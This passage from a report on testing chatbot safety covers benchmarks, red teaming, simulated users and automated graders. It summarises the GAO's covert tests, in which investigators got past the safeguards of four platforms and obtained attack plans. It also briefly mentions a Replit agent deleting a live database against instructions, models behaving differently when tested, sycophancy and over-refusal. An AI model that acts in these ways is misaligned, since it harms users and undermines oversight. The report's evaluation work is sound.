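They illustrate it with refusal rates from AIR 2024, a benchmark of requests that a model should refuse, and query shares from WildChat, a collection of about a million real queries to chatbots. The model is Claude 3 Haiku, from March 2024, and is used here only to show the arithmetic.

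The paper's main table mistakenly swaps the refusal rates for violence and sexual content, and the printed products for those two rows do not follow from the numbers beside them. The table below uses the correct rates from an appendix, with every row recomputed.

| Category | Refusal rate | Share of real queries | Unrefused requests per million queries | Figure printed in the main table |
|---|---|---|---|---|
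| Self-harm | 97.8% | 0.05% | 11 | about 10 |
| Hate and toxicity | 95.1% | 0.14% | 69 | about 70 |
| Violence and extremism | 84.8% | 0.79% | 1,200 | about 11,500 |
| Sexual content | 80.6% | 5.93% | 11,500 | about 1,200 |

Because of the error, a reader of the main table would conclude that violence is the most frequent problem, when sexual content is almost ten times as frequent. The corrected figures support the paper's general point. Claude 3 Haiku failed to refuse sexual requests about nine times as often as requests about self-harm, but the difference is roughly a thousandfold after accounting for how common each type of query is.

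The adjustment can also separate models with similar refusal rates. Claude 3 Sonnet and Claude 3 Opus had overall refusal rates of 84.7% and 84.4% on AIR 2024. The calibrated frequencies for the four categories add up to about 11,600 unrefused requests per million queries for Sonnet and 20,000 for Opus, because Opus refused fewer of the common sexual requests.

These numbers depend on two strong assumptions. The first is that real queries in a category are equivalent to the benchmark's prompts, but many real questions about sex or violence are harmless and deserve an answer. The second is that a company's users resemble WildChat's, which would not be true of a homework app's users. The numbers also measure frequency but not severity, and eleven bad replies about self-harm could easily matter more than 11,500 explicit stories written for adults who asked for them.

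Models with the same benchmark score can differ greatly in potential harm if one is used much more than the other. Yu and colleagues tested newer models on mental-health scenarios involving US teenagers. For suicide attempts resulting in injury, GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Sonnet 5 each fell short of a "good" response in 12.5% of cases. Yet the estimated burden of potential harm was about 14 times as high for GPT-5.6 Sol, mostly because the researchers put ChatGPT's share of use at 59% and Claude's at 3%. The estimate depends on an assumed number of conversations per teenager and on a grader that agreed exactly with an expert on 77% of 30 sampled replies.

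Yu and colleagues also estimate the annual cost of failures. They assume a platform with about 3.65 million queries a year, 1% of them jailbreaks seeking copyrighted material, and apply GPT-4 Turbo's 0.6% failure rate on such prompts. That gives about 220 failures. If 0.2% of these lead to a lawsuit or payment, at $31,591 each, the expected cost is around $14,000 a year, which they round to the order of $10,000. Of the five numbers in this calculation, only the 0.6% comes from the benchmark. The 1% is the share of jailbreaks of every kind, used because no figure exists for copyright alone. The $31,591 is an average on a logarithmic scale, which gives little weight to rare awards in the millions, so the true expected loss could be much higher.

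### What a clean result can rule out

Suppose a chatbot passes every test. Its true failure rate could still be above zero, because a rare failure may simply not have come up. If each test independently has a probability p of failing, the probability that all n tests pass is (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound is the value of p at which a clean run would happen only 5% of the time:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, which gives p ≈ 3/n

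The 3 comes from the natural logarithm of 0.05, which is almost exactly −3. A thousand tests without a failure are therefore still consistent with a failure rate of up to 0.3%, or 30,000 failures in 10 million similar conversations.

| Clean independent tests | 95% upper bound on the failure rate | Failures this allows in 10 million similar conversations |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 3% | 300,000 |
| 1,000 | 0.3% | 30,000 |
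| 12,000 | 0.025% | 2,500 |
| 300,000 | 0.001% | 100 |

Few benchmarks come with such bounds. Yu and colleagues found that 94% of the benchmarks they reviewed mention uncertainty, but usually in a disclaimer, and that most report a single figure without a confidence interval. The total number of tests can also mislead when a benchmark divides them among many behaviours. ImpactBench has 48,540 conversations, which works out at six for each measure and model. A model that behaved well in all six could still fail up to 39% of the time on that measure. (This figure uses the exact formula because 3/n is a poor approximation for so few tests.)

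The bound also holds only if the tests are independent. If a designer makes 1,000 prompts by rewording 50 templates, and all versions of a template pass or fail together, the benchmark contains only 50 independent tests. The upper bound is then about 6%, not 0.3%.

The "similar conversations" condition is harder to meet because designers write most benchmark prompts instead of drawing them at random from real use. Strictly, the bound covers only further prompts of the same kind. If a model answers a thousand single questions without failing, that puts no limit on how often it fails at the fortieth message of a conversation. The bound also fails if a model detects the test and behaves differently in real use, as models sometimes do.

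Sampling real conversations at random would solve the problem of similarity but yield few conversations involving suicide risk. Going by OpenAI's figure of 0.15%, a random thousand weekly users would include only one or two who show explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent, while testers using a benchmark can ask a chatbot a thousand questions about suicide in an afternoon.

### Why benchmarks are still worth running

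Vaccaro, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Human-AI Safety*, argue for studying what people can do with a model's help, but acknowledge that existing tests are "fast, reproducible, and increasingly standardized". Kaiyom and colleagues point out that when developers choose their own safety tests, outsiders cannot compare the results. The UK's AI Safety Institute once published findings on five language models without naming them. HELM Safety, by contrast, ran one set of five benchmarks on 24 named models.

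Keeping the prompts private makes it harder for developers to train a model specifically to score well on them. insideHPC's *MLCommons Releases AILuminate LLM v1.1 with French Language Capabilities* (2025) reports that developers had no advance access to AILuminate 1.1's official prompts or evaluator.

Standard tests can also show whether a safeguard works. Two models from the French company Mistral AI scored "Fair" on AILuminate without a filter on their output and "Good" with one. Because the prompts and grading were the same, the filter probably explains the improvement. Small differences between versions are harder to interpret, since replies vary from run to run.

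Rising scores are more ambiguous. Vaccaro and colleagues cite research in which scores on safety benchmarks correlated with models' general capabilities, so a developer could present general improvement as progress on safety. In September 2026, the non-profit Allen Institute for AI (Ai2) released *BenchMIRT*, a method for auditing benchmarks question by question to find out which capabilities they measure.

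A failed test is much easier to interpret than a passed one. A single reply that encourages self-harm proves that the chatbot can produce such a reply, regardless of how it answered the other 11,999 prompts. Operators can also turn known failures into their own tests. After the Chevrolet incident, any car dealer could have written a few dozen prompts designed to extract a binding offer and run them cheaply before each release.

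## Red teaming and simulated users

Red teaming looks for failures that nobody has listed yet. A car dealer doesn't need it to know to test whether its chatbot will offer a car for $1, because someone else's chatbot has already done so. Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA) recommends combining red teaming with benchmarks. According to its *Starter Kit for Testing LLM-Based Applications for Safety and Reliability* (2026), red teaming can also probe the weaknesses that benchmarks reveal.

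### Who the testers are and what they record

Companies recruit red teamers from their own staff, from security firms, from fields such as medicine or weapons control, and sometimes from the general public. Governments do some of this work too. Rozen and Godoy reported in *What we know about US stress tests of Google, xAI and Microsoft* that the Trump administration had expanded a programme in which government scientists assess the risks of unreleased models.

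The choice of testers matters because people can only report failures they recognise. In February 2025 Singapore published the results of a red-teaming challenge that tested whether safeguards work across Asia-Pacific languages and cultures, according to Rahmat Lim's *Singapore announces new AI safety initiatives*.

The same month, IMDA and its non-profit subsidiary, the AI Verify Foundation, launched a pilot that paired companies running AI applications with specialist testing firms (AI Verify Foundation, *Testing Real World GenAI Systems*). In one pairing, the testing firm AIDX struggled to find knowledge specific to Malaysian culture, so its client, Fourtitude.ai, supplied curated starting prompts. *Fourtitude.ai x AIDX* (AI Verify Foundation, 2025) also describes borderline answers whose acceptability depended on local norms and legal precedents. An outside tester without that knowledge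 could easily pass an offensive answer or flag a harmless one.

A red team's instructions usually name the harms to look for and let testers choose how to elicit them. For each finding, testers need to record the whole conversation, the chatbot's version and settings, the type and severity of the harm, and the number of attempts it took. Without this record, developers may not be able to reproduce the failure or check that they have fixed it. A form with only "pass" and "fail" also leaves no room to record a vaguer warning, such as the one OpenAI's expert testers gave about a GPT-4o update before its release.

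### The GAO's covert tests

In spring 2026, the US Government Accountability Office (GAO), which investigates for Congress, tested the four most-used chatbot platforms (ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Grok) without telling their developers. It released the results in November in *Covert Testing Used Common Platforms to Create Viable Attack Plans* (2026). Investigators worked with experts to choose two scenarios, one involving an explosive device and the other an attack on the electrical grid. They randomly assigned each platform to a scenario and identified the platforms in the results by letter instead of name.

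All four platforms produced information that the GAO judged sufficient to plan and carry out an attack, each in under 12 hours. The investigators checked its viability through research, surveillance and interviews with experts. Every platform's safeguards refused a request, removed information or suspended the account at some point, but the investigators got past them using common techniques.

The safeguards detected at least part of the problem but did not respond in time. According to Raw Story's *Chatbots tricked into plotting mass-casualty bombings as guardrails fail* (2026), one platform provided the information before locking the GAO's account. Another erased parts of a conversation, possibly by mistake.

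These tests cannot rank the products or show how often their safeguards fail. Investigators tested each platform only once, according to ABC News' *AI models used to plan 'viable' attack plots in test despite safeguards* (2026), and did not use the same scenario for all of them. The tests do show that determined people could get dangerous help from all four.

The count also depends on what the tester treats as one trial. FedScoop's *Claude, ChatGPT, Gemini, and Grok produced viable terror plans in test* (2026) reports that one of the companies discussed more than 300 of the GAO's prompts with the agency. The company said that a third received benign answers, a third refusals and a third redirections towards something less harmful. Those thirds leave almost no room for harmful answers, yet the GAO got the information it wanted. The fractions may be rough, or the company may have classed some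 answers as benign that the GAO found useful. A company's safeguards could intervene on two-thirds of the prompts and still fail the GAO's test.

The companies objected that the GAO had no control group to show whether people could find the same material with a search engine. The GAO says that the information was not new but that the platforms assembled it into plans within hours instead of weeks or months. Without a comparison group, that time saving is an estimate. SpaceXAI, which makes Grok, added that the GAO had used a paid US account, which the company considers lower-risk and moderates under different rules. The result for Grok may therefore not apply to free accounts. All four companies said they had improved their products since the tests, but only repeating the tests could confirm this.

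### How a program runs the search

An automated red team replaces the human attacker with a language model. The tester sets a goal, such as getting the chatbot to produce hateful content. The attacking model writes a message as if it were a user, the chatbot replies, and an automated grader scores how far the reply meets the goal. The attacking model uses the reply and the score to revise its message. The loop stops when an attempt succeeds or the tester's budget runs out.

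Changi Airport Group, which operates Singapore's main airport, let the Paris company PRISM Eval run such a loop on a copy of AskMax, its live chatbot for travellers. AskMax filters incoming questions, retrieves airport information, writes a reply with a language model and checks the reply before sending it. AI Verify Foundation's *CAG x Prism Eval x Guardrails* (2025) describes the test, in which PRISM Eval's software submitted about 27,000 adversarial prompts in six areas, including disinformation, hate and violence.

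An LLM judge scored each reply from −2 (complete refusal) to +4 (full compliance with detailed harmful information). A score of 3 or more counted as a successful attack. PRISM Eval and the airport each spent about 50 hours on the work, and the chatbot's developer needed about a week to connect the two systems. PRISM Eval had designed the tool mainly for bare language models, and the pilot concluded that testing complete applications would need more techniques specific to their context.

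Several open tools automate parts of the process, but they generate different things:

- PyRIT, which Microsoft released in 2024, generates adversarial prompts and can run whole conversations in which one model attacks another.
- garak, an Nvidia project, works more like a security scanner. It sends large sets of probes for known weaknesses and reports which ones got through.
- Petri, which Anthropic released in 2025, starts from a tester's short description of a situation. An auditing model then plays the user and invents the surroundings, including simulated tools, and a judge model scores the resulting transcript.
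- Project Moonshot, the AI Verify Foundation's toolkit, includes ready-made benchmarks such as AILuminate. IMDA is gradually adding the test methods in its starter kit.

A developer who runs garak and finds nothing has learned mostly about known weaknesses. Petri can explore new situations, but its results depend on the situations the auditing model generates and on the judge's accuracy.

### Reading an attack success rate

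Testers often summarise such a search as an attack success rate:

attack success rate = successful attempts ÷ all attempts

Some testers count goals instead, and treat a goal as reached if any of several attempts succeeds. This can change the result enormously. If each attempt independently succeeds with probability p, the chance of at least one success in k attempts is:

P(at least one success) = 1 − (1 − p)ᵏ

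The table shows this for a chatbot that gives in to 1% of attempts.

| Attempts allowed per goal | Share of goals reached |
|---|---|
| 1 | 1% |
| 10 | 10% |
| 100 | 63% |
| 500 | 99% |

The same chatbot could thus have a published rate of 1% or 99%. Each attempt in an adaptive loop builds on the last, so the attempts are not independent and real results will not follow this curve exactly. They will still depend on the number of attempts, the attacker's skill, the choice of goals and the grader's threshold. If PRISM Eval had counted scores of 2 as successes, AskMax's attack success rate would have stayed the same or risen, with no change to the chatbot. One lesson the AI Verify Foundation lists from the Fourtitude.ai test is that an attack success rate is difficult to interpret without a baseline.

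PRISM Eval's tool instead reports the average number of steps needed to get an undesirable reply. If every step had the same 1% chance of success, the average would be 100 steps. This gives a better idea of the effort an attacker needs, but readers also need to know how the average accounts for searches that never succeeded. The pilot found no accepted standard for how many steps a public chatbot should withstand. The airport judged the results by its own expectations, and the AI Verify Foundation's account does not include the figures.

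An attack success rate also says little about what happens to ordinary customers. For a live service:

failures = attacks × share that succeed + ordinary conversations × share that go wrong

Suppose a chatbot has a million conversations, of which 1,000 are attacks. If 20% of the attacks succeed and 0.5% of the ordinary conversations go wrong, there are 200 failures from attacks and 4,995 from ordinary use. Halving the attack success rate would prevent 100 failures, or about 2% of the total. These numbers are invented, and they ignore severity. One successful request for help with a bomb could matter more than all the ordinary errors together. But the 20% attack success rate is not the chance that a customer asking about a refund gets a bad answer, and a company that tests only for attacks would learn nothing about the 4,995 ordinary failures.

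### Failures without an attacker

Public records suggest that ordinary use deserves more testing than it gets. In September 2026, *The Agent Incident Registry* contained 487 records of events involving AI agents. In 92 of them, no adversary triggered the failure, and 87 of those 92 failures caused real harm. In one reported case from July 2025, a coding agent on the Replit platform deleted a live database during a freeze on changes, despite repeated instructions not to change anything. By contrast, only five of the 285 records from researchers' demonstrations and vulnerability reports involved real harm.

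Of the 92 records, 44 have little to do with chatbots because they concern autonomous physical machines that don't use generative AI. This count comes from subtracting the registry's figures for generative AI from its totals. Without those records, the pattern is weaker but still there. Among records in which a generative system itself took the action, 81 involved real harm, and 34 of those (42%) had no adversary.

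The registry's paper compares its records with InjecAgent, a test of whether agents obey malicious instructions hidden in the material they read. InjecAgent has 1,054 cases, made by combining 17 tools that people might use with 62 attacks. All of them test failures triggered by an attacker. The registry sorts the places where agents fail into twelve surfaces, and InjecAgent's cases correspond to three of them: workplace assistants, browser agents and coding agents. Consumer chatbots are among the nine it leaves out.

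InjecAgent was designed to test one kind of attack, so it would be unfair to call this a defect. The problem arises when a company treats a good result as evidence that an agent is safe in general. AgentDojo, another agent test, has 97 harmless tasks as well as 629 attack cases, so it can at least show whether an agent manages ordinary work. To reproduce failures like Replit's, the registry suggests varying the workload, the starting state of the system, the agent's permissions and its recovery from errors, without any malicious input.

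Like other incident records, the registry gives no failure rates, and successful attacks may stay secret more often than spectacular accidents do. Its creators work for a company that sells agent-security products, a conflict of interest they disclose. They found most of their material through English-language searches. The second reviewer could see the first reviewer's labels, so the classification has no independent check. These weaknesses affect the percentages more than the finding that attack-only tests miss some failures.

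### Simulating ordinary customers

A simulated user is a program that plays a customer with an everyday goal, such as finding out how to get from one terminal to another. It uses much the same loop as an automated red team, which instead tries to make the chatbot misbehave. If the chatbot gives the simulated user a wrong answer or refuses to help, the test has found a failure that can happen without an attacker.

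Changi's pilot included such a test alongside the red teaming. Guardrails AI, a San Francisco company, generated about 100 multi-turn conversations on each topic in AskMax's knowledge base, the collection of airport information it searches. The simulated customers were meant to sound like real ones in language, tone and purpose, and some asked questions that seldom appear in real data. The company ran the conversations on a copy of the service with a snapshot of the live knowledge base.

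Three automated judges then checked the replies. One split each reply into claims and checked each claim against the knowledge base. Another looked for toxic language, and the third looked for over-refusal, where AskMax declined a question even though the knowledge base contained the answer. An attack test would normally count such a refusal as a success, even though a traveller would consider it a failure. Guardrails AI adjusted the judges over three or four rounds to match the airport's criteria, and people reviewed a sample of the results from every topic.

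The testers changed their priorities midway after seeing recurring patterns in the conversations. They concluded that fixed test sets and red-teaming data cover only a narrow part of what users do, and that finding the most likely failures requires normal-looking conversations. That conclusion comes partly from a company that sells simulation testing. The AI Verify Foundation's account gives no failure rates or examples of errors, so readers cannot check whether the simulated customers found problems that the 27,000 attacks missed.

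With only about 100 conversations per topic, finding no failures would still have been consistent with a failure rate of up to 3%. The judge also checked claims against the same knowledge base that AskMax used, so it would have accepted claims based on outdated entries as correct.

### How closely simulated users resemble real ones

According to the account of the Changi test, the simulated conversations were meant to be realistic. The account reports no comparison with actual travellers' conversations, so how well they matched real use is unknown.

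The simulated conversations probably differed from real ones. Guardrails AI based them on the airport's own documents, so its simulated customers would mostly ask about things the airport had already documented. The company also generated the conversations before replaying them to the chatbot. If the customer's messages were fixed in advance, a simulated customer could not respond to a confusing answer by rephrasing the question, getting annoyed or giving up. A live simulation, in which a model writes each message after reading the last reply, would avoid that problem but cost more.

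Such a test could also miss misreadings, the most common failure in the MonitrLLM study of students' ChatGPT conversations, because a simulated user who starts with a clear written goal and states it clearly would seldom cause them. Designers could give the simulated user a purpose and tell it to leave out a fact that the chatbot needs, such as the traveller's terminal. The grader would then have a written record of what the user wanted, which is an advantage over someone reading a real transcript.

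Even realistic test conversations give a misleading overall failure rate if they cover topics in the wrong proportions. Suppose a chatbot fails in 2% of conversations about check-in and 10% of those about lost property. A test with equal numbers of each would show a failure rate of 6%. If nine in ten real conversations are about check-in and the rest are about lost property, the actual rate would be only 2.8%. As with benchmark scores, an operator can weight each topic by its share of real traffic, but this needs data from after launch or records from an earlier service.

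Operators also have to decide whom to simulate. Simulating adult travellers would reveal little about how well a chatbot for children works, such as the one listed in AI Verify Foundation's *Case Study Compendium*. For that reason, researchers have used simulated teenagers to test chatbots. People still have to make these choices and check the results. IMDA and the AI Verify Foundation said the pilot had shown that human experts were essential at every stage, from designing the tests to interpreting the results, according to Singapore's Economic Development Board (EDB).

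A stricter check of realism would compare the chatbot's failures in simulated and real conversations. An operator could run the simulation before launch, rank the topics by failure rate, and after launch have people review a random sample of real conversations on each topic. If the chatbot failed most often on the same topics in both, the simulated users would be useful even if they did not sound much like real people.

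## Automated graders and their errors

The 27,000 attacks on Changi Airport's chatbot produced thousands of replies that needed marking. In *When Can We Trust LLMs in Mental Health?* (Badawi, Rahimi and colleagues, 2025), experts took five to ten minutes to rate ten replies to a mental-health message. At that pace, rating 27,000 replies once would take 225 to 450 hours. Companies therefore leave most marking to automated graders, whose mistakes carry over into benchmark scores, attack success rates and the results of simulated conversations.

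### Keyword rules, classifiers and language models

A keyword rule grades a reply by the words or patterns in it. Rules take little compute, are predictable, and work well when the text itself is the failure, as with a slur or a leaked card number. But a rule that flags the word "suicide" will flag a reply that gives the number of a suicide crisis line and miss one that encourages self-harm without using the word.

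A trained classifier learns from examples that people have labelled, so it can recognise hateful messages that share no particular word. It is also fast enough to check live messages. But it recognises only the categories in its training data, and a new policy usually requires new labelled examples.

An LLM judge reads the chatbot's reply alongside a rubric, a written standard for what counts as a failure. An operator can change the standard by rewriting a paragraph, so a car dealer could have the judge check whether a reply promises a price. In *What gaps in eval tooling should I be prepared to fill myself?*, Husain and Shankar (2025) advise teams to build most graders from scratch. They argue that a generic "hallucination score" rarely captures the failures that matter to a business, such as a property chatbot offering viewing times that aren't available.

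### From a rubric to a verdict

HealthBench, OpenAI's benchmark of health conversations, uses rubrics that physicians wrote for each case. Hisada, Orimo and colleagues (2026), in *JHealthBench-L*, adapted 79 of the cases for Japan, with about 13 criteria per case. The grading works as follows:

1. The grader receives the conversation, the chatbot's reply and one criterion, such as telling a user with chest pain to call an ambulance (9 points).
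2. It answers "met" or "not met".
3. It repeats this for every other criterion. Criteria that describe errors carry negative points.
4. A program adds up the points for all the criteria met and divides the sum by the highest possible positive total.

A grader can follow these steps correctly and still reach the wrong verdict if the rubric is wrong. In the chest-pain case, Claude Opus 5.5 told the user to call 119, Japan's ambulance number. The case came from Brazil, and the machine-translated rubric gave credit only for Brazilian emergency numbers. The reply scored 0.51 under that rubric and 0.84 under the version revised by Japanese physicians. Of 54 replies from 18 models, none met the translated criterion for calling an ambulance, and 48 met the revised one.

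The models' overall ranking barely changed between the two versions, so a company comparing only total scores could easily have missed the problem.

Adding up points also lets good advice offset a dangerous error. VERA-MH, a test of how chatbots respond to suicide risk, avoids this within each of its five dimensions, such as detecting risk and guiding the user to human help. The most severe problem the grader finds in a dimension determines its rating.

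### Checking a grader against experts

Researchers validate a grader by comparing its marks with expert labels on the same sample of replies. The overall percentage of agreement can be badly misleading when failures are rare.

Hu, Wei and Atluri (2026), in *From Prompt Risk to Response Risk*, tested graders at Microsoft on 1,250 replies. Trained annotators had labelled each reply for hate, sexual content, violence and self-harm, making 5,000 decisions. GPT-5, using a written rubric, agreed with the annotators' severity labels 93.4% of the time. But the annotators had marked only 146 cases as harmful, so a grader that called everything safe would have been right 97% of the time. GPT-5 caught 70 of the harmful cases, a sensitivity of 48%, and raised 233 false alarms, a specificity of about 95%. DeepSeek V3.1 was more accurate than GPT-5, at 96.2%, but caught only 32% of the harmful cases.

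Many of the errors resembled those a keyword rule would make. In 43% of them, the grader reacted to alarming words, and in another 47% the reply discussed a harmful subject to explain or educate.

Cohen's kappa corrects for agreement that would arise by chance:

kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

On the simpler question of harmful or safe, GPT-5 and the annotators agreed on 93.8% of decisions. If GPT-5 had assigned the same number of flags at random, they would still have agreed on about 91.4%, so kappa is only about 0.28. *MHSafeEval* (2026), a test of mental-health safety, shows a similar gap. A grader agreed with experts on 78% to 87% of items, but kappa was between 0.33 and 0.39.

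### When graders match experts

The most encouraging results come from graders that apply detailed criteria. *AI Chatbot Suicide Risk Detection and Response* (Bentley, Belli and colleagues, 2026) tested the VERA-MH rubric on 90 simulated conversations. Three clinicians rated each conversation without knowing which chatbot had produced it. The clinicians agreed with one another at 0.77 on Krippendorff's alpha, which corrects for chance. Four LLM judges agreed with the clinicians' consensus at 0.77 to 0.82.

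The judges were also consistent, with self-agreement of at least 0.92 when each rated the same conversations five times. But they matched only 77% to 85% of the clinicians' ratings of high potential for harm. The clinicians found the simulated users' communication style only somewhat realistic. All the researchers and clinicians worked for Spring Health, which publishes the test's code.

Hisada and colleagues compared nine grader configurations with physicians' verdicts on 997 criteria, using balanced F1, an accuracy score from 0 to 1 that gives equal weight to criteria met and not met. The graders scored 0.795 to 0.851, while two physicians working separately scored 0.756 against each other. The researchers compared the graders with a final answer reached after physicians had settled their disagreements, which is a more stable target than one colleague's opinion, so the higher scores don't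 show that the graders had better medical judgement. *Decomposing Physician Disagreement in HealthBench* (2026) estimates that physicians disagree on about 22.5% of cases, which limits how closely any grader can match them.

Graders do much worse when they have to work out for themselves what a good answer needs. *Same Verdict, Different Reasons* (DeLucia, Huang and colleagues, 2026) tested whether three models could find medical answers that left out something important. The models' AUC, the probability that a grader scores a randomly chosen complete answer above a randomly chosen incomplete one, was only 0.49 to 0.66, and guessing gives 0.5. Even with the graders, clinicians would have had to read at least 90% of all answers to catch 90% of the incomplete ones. When a grader and a clinician both called an answer incomplete, their reasons fully matched only 24.6% of the time.

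Checklists written by a model didn't help the graders. On one of the two datasets, models wrote the criteria for each question, and AUC stayed at about 0.5. On the other, checklists written by clinicians produced much better results, but DeLucia and colleagues excluded those results because a model had used the same checklists to create the correct answers.

The reliability of LLM judges also depends on which quality they are judging. Badawi and colleagues compared four LLM judges with psychiatric experts on replies to 1,000 mental-health messages. The judges were reliable when ranking how much guidance the chatbots gave, with consistency of 0.85 to 0.95 on a scale where 1 is perfect. On safety, consistency was only 0.26 to 0.69. This may be partly because the experts gave every chatbot an average safety score between 4.46 and 4.96 out of 5, so there was little difference to rank. All four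 judges overrated empathy, by up to 0.8 points out of 5.

Better models can improve grading, but newer or larger models are not always better graders. In *When Rubrics Fail*, Farrow, Li and colleagues (2026) found large differences between graders when the rubric was generic and smaller ones when it listed specific facts to check. In the Japanese study, the small open model Qwen3.8-27B scored highest with its reasoning mode off, Claude Opus 5.5 was practically level with it, and GPT-6.1-Sol came last.

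### Correcting a failure rate for grader errors

If researchers know a grader's sensitivity and specificity, they can correct the failure rate it reports. The replies that it flags are a mixture of real failures and false alarms:

observed rate = true rate × sensitivity + (1 − true rate) × (1 − specificity)

Solving for the true rate gives:

true rate = (observed rate + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

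Rogan and Gladen published this correction for imperfect diagnostic tests in 1978. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) recommends it for LLM judges.

Suppose a grader flags 2% of replies and has a sensitivity of 0.6 and a specificity of 0.99. The true rate is then (0.02 + 0.99 − 1) / (0.6 + 0.99 − 1) = 0.01 / 0.59, or about 1.7%. The next table shows how much this rate changes with specificity.

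| Specificity | False alarms per 1,000 acceptable replies | Implied true failure rate |
|---|---|---|
| 1.00 | 0 | 3.3% |
| 0.99 | 10 | 1.7% |
| 0.985 | 15 | 0.9% |
| 0.98 | 20 | 0% |
| 0.97 | 30 | Below zero, which is impossible |

At a specificity of 0.98, false alarms would account for every flag. Sensitivity matters less here, since raising it from 0.6 to 0.8 with specificity at 0.99 would lower the estimate only from 1.7% to 1.3%.

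Measuring specificity this precisely takes many labels. If experts check 200 acceptable replies and the grader wrongly flags two, the measured specificity is 0.99, but the 95% interval runs from about 0.964 to 0.999. The true failure rate could be anywhere from zero to about 3%, even if the grader has marked a million replies. Lee and colleagues give a confidence interval that accounts for uncertainty from both the marked replies and the human labels.

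*Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) warns that the correction also becomes unstable as the sum of the grader's sensitivity and specificity approaches 1. At exactly 1, the grader flags failures and acceptable replies at the same rate, so its flags carry no information.

The formula assumes that the error rates measured in validation also hold for the new data. The share of failures can change without affecting these rates, because sensitivity depends only on the failures and specificity only on the acceptable replies. But the rates will change if failures become harder to recognise or acceptable replies look more like failures. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026), a study of scientific peer review, states this assumption explicitly. It applies error rates from 164 labelled pairs of review comments to 65,704 pairs.

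For chatbots, the assumption can easily fail. In Bentley and colleagues' study, one judge using the same rubric throughout had an agreement with clinicians of 0.92 on conversations with GPT-4o but 0.71 on those with Gemini 3. An operator that changes its chatbot should therefore have experts label a fresh sample of replies before reusing the old correction. Even a perfect correction adjusts only the total and can't identify the failures the grader missed.

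### Failures that graders recognise poorly

Graders often miss errors that they could recognise only with outside facts. Farrow and colleagues took medical answers, inserted one clinical error into each without consulting the rubric, and graded both versions. In one example, the altered answer recommended a hundred times the safe dose, but the two versions received indistinguishable scores because the rubric had no criterion for the dose. Clinicians reviewed a sample of the altered answers, and in 80% of their reviews they judged that the error would change the diagnosis or treatment.

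In a separate test on pairs of correct and false medical answers, the share of difficult pairs with tied scores rose from 3.6% to 39% when the researchers removed the fact-checking criteria from detailed rubrics. Looking up the facts caught some of the missed errors but also flagged some of the original answers. Operators with their own policy documents can check replies against those instead.

Polite but harmful agreement is difficult to detect because it may contain no hostile or forbidden language. For example, a chatbot may warmly endorse a user's plan to stop taking a prescribed medicine. Researchers call excessive agreement and flattery sycophancy. *The Social Sycophancy Scale* (2026) found that people tend to perceive empathy and sycophancy in the same replies, so a grader that rewards warmth may also reward sycophancy.

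An explicit rubric can help automated graders. The grader in *FIGS* (2026), a test of sycophancy in conversations of several turns, checks separately for undue agreement and for appropriate acknowledgement of the user's feelings. Its agreement with human labels on sycophancy was 0.75 on weighted kappa, which penalises large disagreements more heavily, while agreement between humans was 0.60. The grader's agreement with human labels fell to 0.63 on conversations held back for a final test. *Sycophancy Through a Five-Level AI Response Validation Framework* (Yu and Rau, 2026) found that LLM graders ranked five levels of sycophancy correctly but used the rating scale differently from people. Such a grader could show which of two chatbots flatters more, but a pass mark based on human ratings might be wrong for it.

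Harm can also depend on who the user is. In *Safe for Whom?*, Kempermann, Raveenthiran and colleagues (2025) had a grader rate health and financial advice with and without a description of the user. For highly vulnerable users, the rating of the same advice fell from 5 out of 7 ("safe") to 3 ("somewhat unsafe") when the grader saw the description.

Roy Chowdhury and Garimella (2026), in *How Safe Is ChatGPT Health Advice?*, applied a similar method to real conversations donated by users in India, Nigeria, Brazil and Pakistan. For 5,657 health conversations, the users had revealed relevant facts about themselves in earlier chats. When given those facts, the grader changed about one in four of its low-risk ratings to high-risk. Ratings of fitness advice changed most, with the high-risk share rising by 26 to 30 percentage points. A workout that suits most adults may be dangerous for someone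 recovering from surgery.

Neither study validated its grader against clinicians, so the size of the effect is uncertain. A grader that has read a list of illnesses may become too cautious. In Roy Chowdhury and Garimella's study, however, the grader gave 12% to 14% of conversations a higher safety score when it had the extra information. One author read 128 conversations that the grader had rated high-risk without seeing user histories and found a concrete problem in each. That check supports those flags, but it doesn't show how many failures the grader missed or whether its ratings based on user histories were right.

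### Graders that share the chatbot's mistakes

A grader may approve a false answer because it would have given the same answer itself. In their study of correlated errors, Kim and colleagues tested this by using some models to mark others' answers to multiple-choice questions. They found that the judges overstated the accuracy of weaker models, especially those from the same company, and understated the accuracy of stronger models, whose correct answers they sometimes marked wrong.

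The bias extends beyond a company's own models. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) measured how similarly models behave and found that judges gave higher scores to models more like themselves, with an average correlation of 0.84 between similarity and score. The relationship remained after the researchers controlled for the models' accuracy, which could explain some of the correlation because more accurate models also tend to resemble capable judges.

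Bentley and colleagues advise against using a model to grade itself or its own family, and suggest pooling several judges. Their evidence of bias in such grading was mixed, and models from different companies also share many errors. Kim and colleagues recommend checking each combination of judge and chatbot against known correct answers. A grader may catch 80% of other chatbots' failures but a much smaller share of those from a chatbot that makes the same errors as the grader, so the labelled sample has to include replies from the chatbot the company runs.

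## Testing the whole service: wrong policies, unintended promises and leaks

Experts can label a chatbot's replies only if they know the right answers. For a fare refund, the right answer is in the airline's rules, which a general test of the model does not cover. A mistake in the documents, system prompt or settings that supply those rules can make a good model misinform customers. Whole-service tests therefore compare the application's replies with the rules themselves.

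### The Air Canada refund

On 11 November 2022, after a grandmother's death, Jake Moffatt asked the chatbot on Air Canada's website about bereavement fares. The chatbot replied that customers who had already travelled could claim the reduced fare within 90 days of the ticket's issue. The reply linked to an Air Canada page with the opposite rule, that the airline did not consider requests made after travel. Moffatt flew from Vancouver to Toronto and back at full price, applied for the reduction and did not get it. In February 2023 an airline employee admitted that the chatbot had used "misleading words".

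In *Moffatt v. Air Canada*, a small claims case before British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal, the airline argued that it was not liable for information from its agents, servants or representatives, including a chatbot. Rivers (2024), who decided the case, called this "a remarkable submission" and held the company responsible for everything on its website, whether on a static page or in a chatbot's reply. Customers had no reason to know that one part of the site was accurate and another was not.

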